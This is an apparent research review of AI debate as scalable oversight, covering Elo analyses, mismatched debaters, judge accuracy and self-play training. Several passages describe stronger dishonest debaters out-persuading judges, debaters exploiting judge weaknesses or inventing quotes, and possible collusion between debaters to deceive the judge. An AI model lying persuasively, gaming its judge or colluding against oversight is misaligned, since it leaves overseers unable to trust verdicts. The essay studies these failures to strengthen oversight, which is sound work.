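Two debaters with equal ratings each win half of their debates against each other. The stronger debater wins 64% of the time with a 100-point lead, 76% with 200 points, and 91% with 400. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set the rating of Claude 2.1 with a single attempt at each argument to zero and measured the others from there.

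A debater's overall rating combines its results from defending correct and incorrect answers. Some answers are easier to defend, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and the researchers averaged the two win rates. They didn't need to know the correct answers, because the overall rating depends only on which debater the judge picked.

With an answer key, researchers could split the same results by side. The formula then compares the honest debater's rating for correct answers with the dishonest debater's rating for wrong answers. A debater's truth advantage is its rating for correct answers minus its rating for wrong answers, measured in rating points instead of percentage points.

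### The 2024 tournament

The twenty debaters ran on only four language models. Seven used GPT-4-Turbo, seven used Claude 2.1, five used GPT-3.5-Turbo, and one used Claude 1.3. Debaters that used the same model differed in how many attempts they made at each argument, up to 32, and in whether a critic helped them revise it.

Having every debater play every other would have taken 190 matches, so the researchers used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores and never play the same one twice. They stopped after four rounds and 40 matches. In each match, the two debaters argued 291 questions from the reading test, then swapped answers and argued them again, which produced 80 win rates across the tournament. GPT-4-Turbo judged every debate twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time, because model judges tend to favour one position.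 The researchers then chose the ratings that best predicted these win rates.

Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this truth advantage grew with their overall rating. Each of the 20 debaters then debated a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues concluded that on this test telling the truth is easier than lying, and that training models to win debates may make the outcomes more truthful. They call the result weak evidence that optimal play produces true information.

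The rise in the truth advantage and the rise in accuracy are nearly the same finding. In self-play, one model argues both sides, so the predicted accuracy depends only on the truth advantage, which is the difference between the model's honest and dishonest ratings. A truth advantage of 100 points gives a predicted accuracy of 64%, and one of 200 points gives 76%. The self-play debates are useful because they show that the pattern holds on new questions, but they don't show how accurate the judge would be if one debater were better than the other.

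The same limit applies to the headline accuracies of 76% and 88%. Both come from GPT-4-Turbo debating itself, so they describe matched pairs only.

### Why the advantage grew

The 20 debaters provide fewer than 20 independent cases for the trend. The underlying language model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, so much of the pattern comes from differences between four models, including how accurately they quoted the story. GPT-4-Turbo mostly used quotes that passed verification, while weaker debaters more often invented quotes or used ones that matched the story poorly. Since the judge discounts unverified quotes, a debater with the correct answer loses much of its advantage when it misquotes, so part of the trend may come from stronger models copying text more accurately. Once models can reliably quote accurately, further improvements in skill might help the correct side less.

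Accidental concessions are a less convincing explanation. Choosing the best of many attempts should discard most of these concessions and so strengthen the wrong side. In a comparison limited to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N, accuracy in debate still rose as the debaters became more persuasive. If the correct side had been winning mainly because its opponent conceded by accident, we would expect accuracy to fall, as it did in consultancy.

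The choice of judge also matters. GPT-4-Turbo both scored the best-of-N attempts and judged the matches, so the selection favoured arguments that persuade that particular model. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, stronger debaters still led to higher judge accuracy. But debaters can also benefit from model judges' weaknesses without arguing better. In an early tournament, debaters who wrote longer arguments got higher ratings, so the researchers limited the length.

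In a small experiment, the model judges' ratings only roughly predicted what persuades people. Human judges read debates in which each of two low-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with four attempts (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen (rated −60), argued against a copy of itself. People were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen attempts (rated 141), which fits the trend. But their accuracy was very similar for the two low-rated debaters, despite the 139-point gap between them.

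### What the ratings predict for unequal debaters

Ratings by side let us predict the results of debates between different models. Suppose a weak model is rated 40 when it argues for the correct answer and −40 when it argues for the wrong one, while a strong model is rated 200 and 100. These numbers are invented, but they follow the tournament's pattern that stronger models have a larger truth advantage (here, 100 points against 80).

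| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Lead of the correct side | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (40) | Weak (−40) | 80 points | 61% |
| Strong (200) | Strong (100) | 100 points | 64% |
| Strong (200) | Weak (−40) | 240 points | 80% |
| Weak (40) | Strong (100) | −60 points | 41% |

In self-play, moving from the weak model to the strong one raises accuracy from 61% to 64%, so stronger debaters seem to help. When the strong model debates the weak one, the judge is right 80% of the time if the strong model has the correct answer, but only 41% of the time, worse than a coin toss, if it has the wrong one. Averaging over both side assignments gives 61%, the same as for the weak model against itself, so this average hides how badly the judge does when the stronger debater is lying.

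By the same formula, a stronger liar wins most debates when its general lead in persuasiveness is larger than the average of the two models' truth advantages. Here the weak model's two ratings are centred on 0 and the strong model's on 150, a lead of 150 points. The truth advantages average 90 points, so the strong model wins most debates even when it is lying.

Suppose both models have the same truth advantage and the judge is right 76% of the time in self-play. A liar then wins half its debates against an honest opponent if it is persuasive enough to beat that opponent 76% of the time on questions where the facts favour neither side. Higher accuracy in self-play gives more protection. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 346 points, compared with 200 points for 76%. But a difference of 200 or 300 points between two models is not unusual, as the tournament shows.

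### A real mismatch

The Swiss system mostly avoids lopsided matches, but it produced a few. GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight attempts won its first two matches, both against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the third round it met GPT-4-Turbo with 32 attempts and won only 18.1% of the verdicts.

Khan and colleagues list one win rate for each match. They ran every match twice, with the correct and wrong answers swapped between the debaters, so the figure is presumably the average of the two. If so, GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rates against GPT-4-Turbo with the correct and the wrong answer add up to 36.2%. Even if GPT-3.5-Turbo lost every debate in which it had the wrong answer, it won at most 36.2% of those in which it had the correct one, so the judge was right in at most 36.2% of the latter.

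The same arithmetic works for the other matches. The table gives some of them, all with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | Weaker debater's win rate | Highest possible accuracy when the weaker one is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 attempt | Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | 13.5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 attempts | GPT-4-Turbo, 32 attempts | 18.1% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 attempt | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 attempts | 22.6% | 45% |
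| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 attempts | Claude 2.1, 4 attempts and 8 critiques | 27.5% | 55% |
| Claude 2.1, 1 attempt | GPT-4-Turbo, 1 attempt | 41.8% | 84% |

In the third row, the same language model argues both sides, and the sides differ only in effort, with sixteen attempts for one and one for the other. That was enough for the liar to win at least 55% of the debates in which it had the extra attempts. Effort mattered less for the strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo. With eight attempts, it won 49.1% of its debates against a copy with 32, so the extra attempts gained almost nothing.

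The true figures are probably below these ceilings, which assume that the weaker debater never won with a wrong answer. A rough estimate is possible for GPT-3.5-Turbo against GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy of about 76% in self-play implies a truth advantage of almost 200 points. If the two models' truth advantages averaged that much, GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall win rate of 18.1% would split into about 32% with the correct answer and 5% with the wrong one. The judge would be right 32% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo lied and 95% of the time when it told the truth, an average of about 64%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's truth advantage was probably smaller, which would lower the 32%.

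How badly the honest side does also depends on the judge. On the same transcripts, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 25.3% of the match against GPT-4-Turbo when Claude 2.1 judged and 30.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The ceilings on its win rate when honest rise to 51% and 61%, so the liar may not have won most of those debates. Weaker judges responded less to the difference in skill between the debaters, but they were also less accurate when the debaters were copies of the same model.

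### A smaller gain on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues repeated the rating exercise on a wider range of subjects. On several of their nine tasks, stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. The gain was smaller than in earlier studies, including the 2024 one.

For unequal debaters, it matters how much the truth advantage grows. In self-play, a small rise in accuracy means that it grew only a little. If models become much more persuasive in general but only slightly better at defending the truth relative to a lie, a given skill gap becomes easier to produce while the protection against it hardly changes. In the invented example, the strong model gains 150 points overall but only 20 points of truth advantage, and the judge then sides with the strong liar.

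Some of the difference between the two studies may come from the questions. Only three of the nine tasks gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge could use its own knowledge, so the quality of the debate influenced the verdict less. On those six, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, and only when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak.

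Chance also makes small trends hard to see. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. If a judge's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy on that many questions will usually fall between 67% and 83%. A gain of three or four points from one debater to the next could therefore be detected only as a pattern across several tasks.

### Does honesty pay?

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose replacing judge accuracy as a measure because it can also mislead in other ways. In their example protocol, OpenTrust, a model is free to choose any answer and the judge always accepts it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school maths problems, so OpenTrust would score higher on accuracy than many real protocols, even though it involves no oversight.

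Their alternative is the *agent score difference*. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the true one, and p₂ the probability when it argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₂.

The difference measures how much more the model gains by arguing for the truth. In OpenTrust, the judge believes both answers completely, so the difference is zero.

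In the paper's numerical example, the judge assigns 80% probability to the adviser's answer when the adviser is honest and 60% when it lies. The agent score difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Both probabilities are above 50%, so the judge sides with the adviser either way. If the adviser lies half of the time, judge accuracy is therefore 50%. The adviser still scores higher when it is honest, so training the model on the judge's probabilities would push it towards the truth, even though the judge's verdicts are no better than guessing.

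In the standard debate experiment, where identical debaters write their arguments at the same time, the agent score difference adds no information beyond the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer. The judge sees the same transcript whichever copy we call the agent, so p₂ is 1 − p₁. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out this equivalence. It does not hold for a single adviser or for two debaters of different strength.

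We can apply the measure to the invented models by treating their win rates as the judge's probabilities. Against a copy of itself, the strong model wins 64% with the truth and 36% with a lie. Against the weak model, it wins 80% with the truth and 59% with a lie. Telling the truth still helps, but the gain shrinks from 28 percentage points to 21 because a weak opponent exposes fewer lies. For their experiments, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which simplifies their formula to twice the gap between the two win rates, or 0.56 against a copy and 0.43 against the weak model.

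Both values are positive, even though the judge is wrong in 59% of the debates in which the strong model lies. The agent score difference therefore can't replace judge accuracy for unequal debaters. Developers can use the score difference to assess whether training would reward honesty, but anyone acting on a verdict needs the judge's accuracy for each side separately.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five debaters based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave the largest score difference of the protocols they tested, and consultancy did worse than a judge who heard no arguments. Debaters with higher *expected agent scores*, the researchers' measure of ability, also had larger score differences. Sudhir and colleagues present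 this as a reproduction of the 2024 trend.

That trend may partly result from how the measures are defined. The expected agent score averages a model's scores for the true and the false answer, weighted by how likely the model is to argue for each. When both debaters are copies of the same model, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so with equal weights a larger truth advantage can't raise the average. If the weights instead favour whichever answer scores higher, as in one version the researchers describe, a larger truth advantage automatically raises the average. A correlation between the two measures would then be weak evidence about whether abler debaters favour the truth.

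The experiment also depends on models lying competently when told to, which the researchers say all results of this kind assume. Grade-school maths is a poor subject for this because models in the earlier experiments tended to give up on wrong maths answers. A large score difference on such problems may partly reflect how poorly the dishonest side debated.

### Scaling laws that keep the debaters equal

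Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also use Elo ratings in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, but to compare the judge with the debaters instead of one debater with another. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape supervision. In their version of debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Each model gets a separate rating for each role.

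They then plot these ratings against general ability, measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The curve they fit has three parts. Below a minimum ability *g₁*, models can't play the game, and the curve is flat. Between *g₁* and *g₂*, it rises by α points for each point of general ability. Above *g₂*, models already play as well as anyone can, and the curve is flat again.

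On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common mistakes, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed constant. The patterns were similar on the reading test and a set of logic puzzles. On a fourth set, made up of yes-or-no reading questions, both ratings were mostly flat. The researchers see the result as promising because a supervisor that specialises in judging might stay effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

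If stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, they would lose to the judge more often and their ratings would fall. The flat line for the debaters therefore means that judges did about equally well whether the debaters were strong or weak. Khan and colleagues found a larger gain in judge accuracy from stronger debaters. The flat line is closer to the modest gain that Kenton and colleagues reported.

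The flat line also depends on how the researchers set up the games. They recorded results for each pair of one judge model and one debater model, so the two debaters in a game were presumably copies of the same model. A more capable debater model then improves both the liar and the truth-teller, and the two improvements can cancel out. Engels and colleagues call the flat line an expected result of debate's adversarial nature. If only the liar improved, we would have no reason to expect a flat line.

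They assume that both debaters argue against each other in good faith, but acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. They also note that models may be better at arguing for certain positions regardless of which are true, but treat this as outside the paper's scope. The paper therefore doesn't cover a dishonest debater who holds back, or an honest debater who argues badly for an answer it doesn't believe.

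The paper's best-known number for debate is a 51.7% success rate in *nested scalable oversight*, in which a trusted weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. This is the rate with the best number of steps when the final model is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability. At the same gap, the best rates for the other three games in the study are between 9% and 14%. However, a debate judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, as the researchers acknowledge, while random play almost never wins the other games. The fitted curves therefore give debate almost no advantage over guessing at this gap, even with matched debaters who argue in earnest.

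### The same debater with different judges

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues uses much newer models and shows how researchers currently vary the judges but keep the debater the same. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate. The judges included 507 people, spread over five conditions, and eight language models.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.

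The accuracy of people who judged debates individually rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). Consultancy didn't help, as accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting, which combines several people's verdicts according to their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gave mixed results, even when the researchers hadn't instructed them to hold any particular belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop wasn't significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so debate had little to add.

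Holding the debater constant is a sensible way to compare judges, but it doesn't measure how well the debater lies. The main results don't rate Opus 4.5 separately on each side, and the researchers didn't replace either debater with a weaker or stronger model. We can't tell from the 57.6% whether people saw the dishonest side lie well and lose on the facts, or lose because it was reluctant to lie and made less effort than its opponent. The researchers acknowledge the related limit that assigning the statements tests average cases, not the worst claims an adversary could choose to defend.

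Requiring each debater to keep to a consistent line may also have handicapped the dishonest side, because that line was a broad position on the whole topic. A debater defending a false detail about American policy in the 1970s had to stay consistent with the idea that supersonic airliners never existed. A liar free to choose would probably defend only the detail and not dispute the obvious facts.

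The study's finding that incorrect views can be more persuasive than correct ones concerns the judges. After the debate, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, again given a mix of correct and wrong beliefs, discussed the question. Outnumbered copies with the correct belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while outnumbered copies with the wrong belief switched to the right answer in 17.7%. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. These results don't measure how well Opus 4.5 argued for false statements, because the judges were defending beliefs the researchers had given them, not trying to win a debate.

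The human result allows a rough estimate of how much inequality it could withstand. By the Elo formula, 57.6% accuracy in debates between copies corresponds to a lead of about 53 points for the correct side, compared with about 346 points for the human judges of 2024. The 2024 judges had no reason to favour either answer, whereas many of the 2026 judges began with a mistaken belief that the honest debater had to overcome. The 2026 sample was also small, as the percentages are consistent with 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. If the estimate is roughly right, a liar who would beat the truth-teller in 58% of evenly balanced debates could persuade about half of the 2026 judges.

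## Experiments that pit a stronger liar against a weaker truth-teller

The 2024 tournament produced lopsided matches by accident, and its ratings only let us predict how a stronger liar would do against a weaker honest debater. A few researchers have tested this directly by making the sides unequal on purpose. In a small hackathon project, Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes had a very large model argue the dishonest side, while a model about fifty times smaller argued the honest side and also served as judge. In the 73 cases they tabulated, the judge caught the dishonest side less often after a debate than the small model did by checking the work alone. The project had no run between equal debaters, so we can't tell how much the mismatch contributed to this result.

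A theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), had predicted that stronger debaters would win even in situations that favour the weaker one, as happens when people play Go. It added that a losing debater might complicate the game on purpose to make the outcome more random.

By contrast, another small experiment, posted online in 2026, used equal debaters and varied only the strength of the judge. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented worlds three times. Both copies had a page-long description of the world, and the judge had none. When the judge was the same 70B model, the liar won 6 of the 318 debates (1.9%). When the judge was a model with 8 billion parameters, the liar won 59 (18.6%).

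The experimenter then let the judge check a few claims with another model that had read the description. This made both judges worse. With two checks allowed, the liar won 30 debates in front of the large judge (9.4%) and 83 in front of the small one (26.1%). Sometimes the judge checked an honest claim that was broadly true, got a "no" because the description didn't support some detail, and turned against the honest side. Sometimes it checked a claim by the liar that was true but irrelevant, and credited the liar. With twenty checks, the large judge made no mistakes, but this was tested in only 39 debates.

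These results may overstate how well the honest side did. A judge that is right 98% of the time without having read anything about a world may be relying on the wording of the answers, since a language model wrote both. The published results don't include the judge's accuracy without a debate, which would have settled this.

Tests with unequal debaters are rare partly because researchers define judge accuracy as accuracy in debates between copies of the same model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) both use this definition. In the first, every model debated every other, but the researchers used these mixed matches only to calculate win rates. Researchers may therefore run thousands of mismatched debates without reporting how often the judge got the answer right.

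### Eleven models on both sides

The largest set of unequal debates comes from *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025). The paper proposed debate as a new way to rank language models, because exam-style tests lose their value once models have seen the questions in training. Eleven models debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam set. Each pair debated every question twice, switching which model defended the official answer and which attacked it, for a total of 5,500 debates. GPT-4o judged them without seeing which answer was official.

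Cao and Zhao told the attacking model that the official answer was incorrect and let it choose its own alternative. Debates lasted two to five rounds. If GPT-4o hadn't decided after five, the official answer won.

The stronger model typically won between 70% and 90% of its debates against a weaker one. In the most extreme case described, Mistral 7B, the weakest of the eleven models, defended the correct answer against DeepSeek V3, which won the most debates overall. Mistral won five of 50 debates (10%). With so few debates, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, but even 22% is below the 50% accuracy a judge would get by guessing at random.

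GPT-4o had answered 36 of the same 50 questions (72%) correctly on its own. After hearing Mistral and DeepSeek debate them, it picked the correct side on five. It therefore misjudged at least 31 questions that it had answered correctly alone. Judging a debate about an exam question is a somewhat different task from answering it, but the drop is too large for that to matter much.

The judge would have done better with the sides reversed. But even if it had been right in every debate in which DeepSeek defended the official answer, its accuracy over both assignments would be only 55%. The ceiling calculation from the 2024 matches also applies here. If a stronger model wins 70% of its debates, averaged over both sides, the weaker one wins at most 60% of those in which it has the correct answer. If the stronger model wins 90%, the weaker one's maximum is 20%.

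The attacker was told that the official answer was wrong, so it had no reason to concede. These debates therefore come closer to a test of skill than the earlier experiments did. But the attacker had other advantages, since it could choose whichever wrong answer it found easiest to defend, and the judge had no verified quotes to rely on, unlike in the reading test.

The weak honest debater also lacked knowledge as well as persuasive skill. Mistral 7B could answer only 34% of the questions by itself, so on most of them it was defending an answer that it couldn't have worked out. In another experiment, Cao and Zhao fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions. Its exam accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates than before. Giving a weak model the right answer evidently doesn't enable it to defend that answer.

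Cao and Zhao count these results as a success. Only one result across the 55 pairs of models broke an otherwise consistent ranking, and the ranking was perfectly consistent when they repeated the test with several open models on the 448 questions of GPQA. A benchmark is supposed to show which model is better, so the better model should win with either answer. But a judge trying to answer the question needs the correct answer to win, even when the weaker model defends it. Cao and Zhao also found that weaker judges can reliably identify the stronger debater, which does not help a judge find the correct answer.

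Some of the official answers in MMLU-Pro may be wrong, so the attacker may occasionally have been right, but that can't explain 45 wins out of 50. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would presumably be better at both defending and attacking correct answers, and there is still a gap between small models and leading ones.

### Which model wins, and how strong the honest side has to be

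A course project compared two models that were much closer in ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. The models debated 25 yes-or-no reading questions and 25 exam questions from MMLU, then swapped roles. Gemini won more often on both sets, and both models did better when arguing for the correct answer.

That truth advantage varied a lot. Gemini won about 19 percentage points more often with the correct answer on the exam questions, while Claude won 0.3 points more often with it on the reading questions. With 25 questions in each set, chance could produce a gap of 19 points. The exam questions were also where debaters changed their answers partway through or admitted that they had been defending a mistake. The larger advantage there is what we'd expect if these concessions had caused some of it.

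*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of debater and judge, and debate improved the judge's score in three. The results suggest that a critic helps a weak judge only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If so, an honest debater that is a copy of the judge, as in the hackathon project, would be of little help.

Even in the pairings that improved, the critic didn't always help by exposing wrong answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, adding a critic made the judge accept correct answers 33 points more often, but also wrong answers 8.5 points more often. In two of the other pairings, the critic mainly led the judge to reject wrong answers, as intended.

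A weak honest debater may also change its answer if the rules allow it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) covers discussions among five models that can revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. It tracks 487 cases in which a model adopted another's answer. The model went from right to wrong in 166 cases (34%) and from wrong to right in 146 (30%), and it was wrong both before and after in the other 175.

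They then showed three models a wrong answer with a plausible explanation written for that question. The models adopted the wrong answer 87%, 54% and 37% of the time, in 500 trials each. The researchers selected the questions and wrote the explanations for this test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary discussions. The difference between the models is more informative, because it suggests that some would make far worse judges or honest debaters than others.

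### If a person takes the honest side

Developers who don't trust any strong model to argue honestly could have a person argue the honest side, but the skill gap could then be large. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat about something non-political.

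| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56) | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), a bigger gap than the 3.6 points between ordinary people and the champions. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

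After two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, the returning debaters were still 4.1 points behind it. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally it replied almost instantly with around 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

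The word limits in most debate experiments would probably remove much of the AI's advantage. But the slowed-down AI still tied with coached champions, who moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary people did, so an average person on the honest side would probably remain well behind it.

The study measured changes in opinion on policy proposals, which have no correct answer, and nobody argued against the persuader, so we can't convert a lead of 4.6 points into a judge's accuracy. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A debate opponent is supposed to point out inaccurate claims, but we don't know how well a slower and less persuasive opponent would do it.

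Liu and colleagues used questions with right answers, and Claude moved quiz takers further than paid people did, toward both right and wrong answers. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, but language models didn't. The researchers suggest that the truth advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. They also offer a less worrying explanation, which is that people did better with the truth partly because they are bad at deliberate deception.

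### Would the debaters be copies of one model?

The main objection to all of these experiments is that nobody proposes to run debate between unequal models. In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so no developer would have to rely on Mistral 7B to argue against DeepSeek V3. The theory also doesn't require perfect debaters if the two are evenly matched. In prover-estimator debate, under its stability assumptions, the honest side can win with computation comparable to the liar's.

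This reply is right about general ability. Copies of a model know the same things, write equally well and have the same weaknesses, so the results from mismatched models don't carry over directly to debates between copies. But two copies can still differ in willingness, information and effort.

Willingness is the best-documented difference between the two copies. One copy has to argue against what it believes, which made every model in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* less persuasive. Khan and colleagues recommend identical instructions partly because the judge could identify the lying copy from even a subtle difference in behaviour, but identical instructions don't make the copies equally willing to argue their sides.

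Copies of a model also don't always have the same information. Both have the story in the reading test, but suppose one copy has written a long proof and the other has to check whether it is sound. The checker has only the finished proof, without the author's information about which steps were difficult or skipped. If the author is the dishonest side, the honest copy has to rediscover that information. Developers could give it the author's working notes, but this helps only if the notes are complete and truthful.

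Two copies of the same model can differ in effort even under the same word limit. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used one model as both debaters and the judge. They told the honest copy to explain the correct answer neutrally and the dishonest copy to argue forcefully for a falsehood. Each debater wrote one statement, with no rebuttals. The experiment covered five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA questions and ten word limits.

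They measured how often the judge picked the false answer, and also the same rate weighted by the judge's confidence. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30 of 100 questions, with an average confidence of 0.9, and right on the other 70, with an average confidence of 0.6. The plain rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 27 / (27 + 42), or about 39%, because this judge is more confident when it is wrong.

Even the smaller models often persuaded copies of themselves that a false answer was true, and the judges were often highly confident in these mistakes. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. But Agarwal and Khanna didn't test two copies that both argued forcefully, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the unequal instructions. The judges were no stronger than the debaters, and a rebuttal might have exposed many of the false answers.

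The asymmetry in these experiments may also arise naturally. An honest debater that has learned to state its uncertainty will sound less sure than a liar that hasn't. Extra attempts at each argument can also make copies of the same model unequal, as the 2024 tournament showed.

Some developers may also have a reason not to use copies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that debaters whose rewards aren't strictly opposed have an incentive to cooperate, possibly at the expense of accuracy, and Engels and colleagues share this worry. A developer who suspects a strong model of deception can hardly count on a copy of it to expose the deception. The obvious alternative is an older, weaker model that the developer trusts, but that brings back the mismatch that copies were supposed to prevent. Using copies to avoid a mismatch therefore works best for training, where developers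 can reward each side for beating the other, and less well for checking a model they already distrust.

### What a convincing test would need

None of these experiments shows how much judge accuracy falls as the liar gets stronger. The hackathon and course projects are small, appear to be unreviewed, and used models that are now old. Cao and Zhao's tournament is much larger, but they designed it to rank models and didn't include debates between copies of the same model as a baseline.

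A better experiment would use a strong and a weak model in all four combinations on the same questions: both strong, both weak, strong liar against weak truth-teller, and the reverse. Debates between copies of the same model would show the effect of the facts and any reluctance to lie, and debates between the two models would show what the skill gap adds. The judge should also answer every question without a debate, to show whether debating makes its answers less accurate. Testing several gap sizes would help show how large a gap the method can tolerate in practice. The experiment could also check the Elo formula's prediction of that limit.

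The sample would have to be larger than in most of these projects. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65%, an experiment needs about 325 debates in each combination. With 50 in each, it could reliably detect only a fall of around 25 points. Cao and Zhao ran 5,500 debates, so cost shouldn't be an obstacle with model judges. Human judges would be more expensive, but results with model judges may not apply to humans.

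The hardest requirement is getting the liar to try its best. Michael and colleagues say that researchers will have to put more optimisation pressure on debaters before anyone can tell whether there are strong dishonest strategies that human debaters missed. A helpful-only model would avoid some of the reluctance to lie, and experimenters should count concessions and report accuracy with and without them. They should also vary skill, information and effort in separate runs, for instance by using different models, giving one side extra notes, or allowing one side sixteen attempts and the other only one. If the weak side differs in all of these at once, developers won't know what to fix after a bad result.

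## Training both sides to win

The most direct way to make a debater argue hard for a wrong answer is to reward it for winning. Self-play training does this, so debaters should concede less often, and no one has to tell the model which answer is wrong. If the judge is still mostly right after this training, the likely reason is that the facts favor the correct answer.

Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Suppose a model argues in earnest for a wrong answer in one debate out of 20 and concedes in the rest. Over 10,000 training debates, it argues in earnest about 500 times, gets more reward each time than it would by conceding, and learns to do it more often. If it argued in earnest only once in 100,000 debates, it would have only about a 10% chance of doing so during training, and it would probably keep conceding. Best-of-N, which Khan and colleagues used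 as a stand-in for training, has the same limit because it can only pick from what the model writes.

Self-play training improves both the honest and the dishonest side, so accuracy falls if the dishonest side gains more and rises if the honest side does. If earlier results were inflated because the dishonest side lied poorly, we'd expect training to lower accuracy.

### Two experiments on the reading test

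Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes an early attempt with models based on Claude 2. Two copies each wrote one argument about a story that the judge couldn't see. Neither saw the other's argument, because in earlier trials at Anthropic the models had ignored their opponents and lost track of the debate over several rounds. The winning argument's reward was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the losing argument's reward was the negative of that difference. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, on 1,586 questions with known answers, and tested the models on 500 others.

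| Judge's training | Accuracy with the debate | Accuracy of a judge without the debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 steps | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 steps | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, and best-of-N improved them further. But each accuracy in the table averages over debaters of every strength, so the 4.6-point rise came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of debater strength on accuracy in self-play, and suspected that the models of the time weren't capable enough to show one.

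The update also plots judge accuracy against the difference in Elo rating between the honest and dishonest debaters, a comparison most debate experiments leave out. Radhakrishnan reports that these differences affected accuracy "quite seriously", though the judge with 50 steps of training handled them notably better than the less trained judges. A better judge may therefore be one way to tolerate unequal debaters, but this judge was trained using the correct answers. To test whether its skill carries over, Radhakrishnan proposed freezing the judge, training the debaters on a new kind of task, and seeing whether the judge's verdicts there become reliable.

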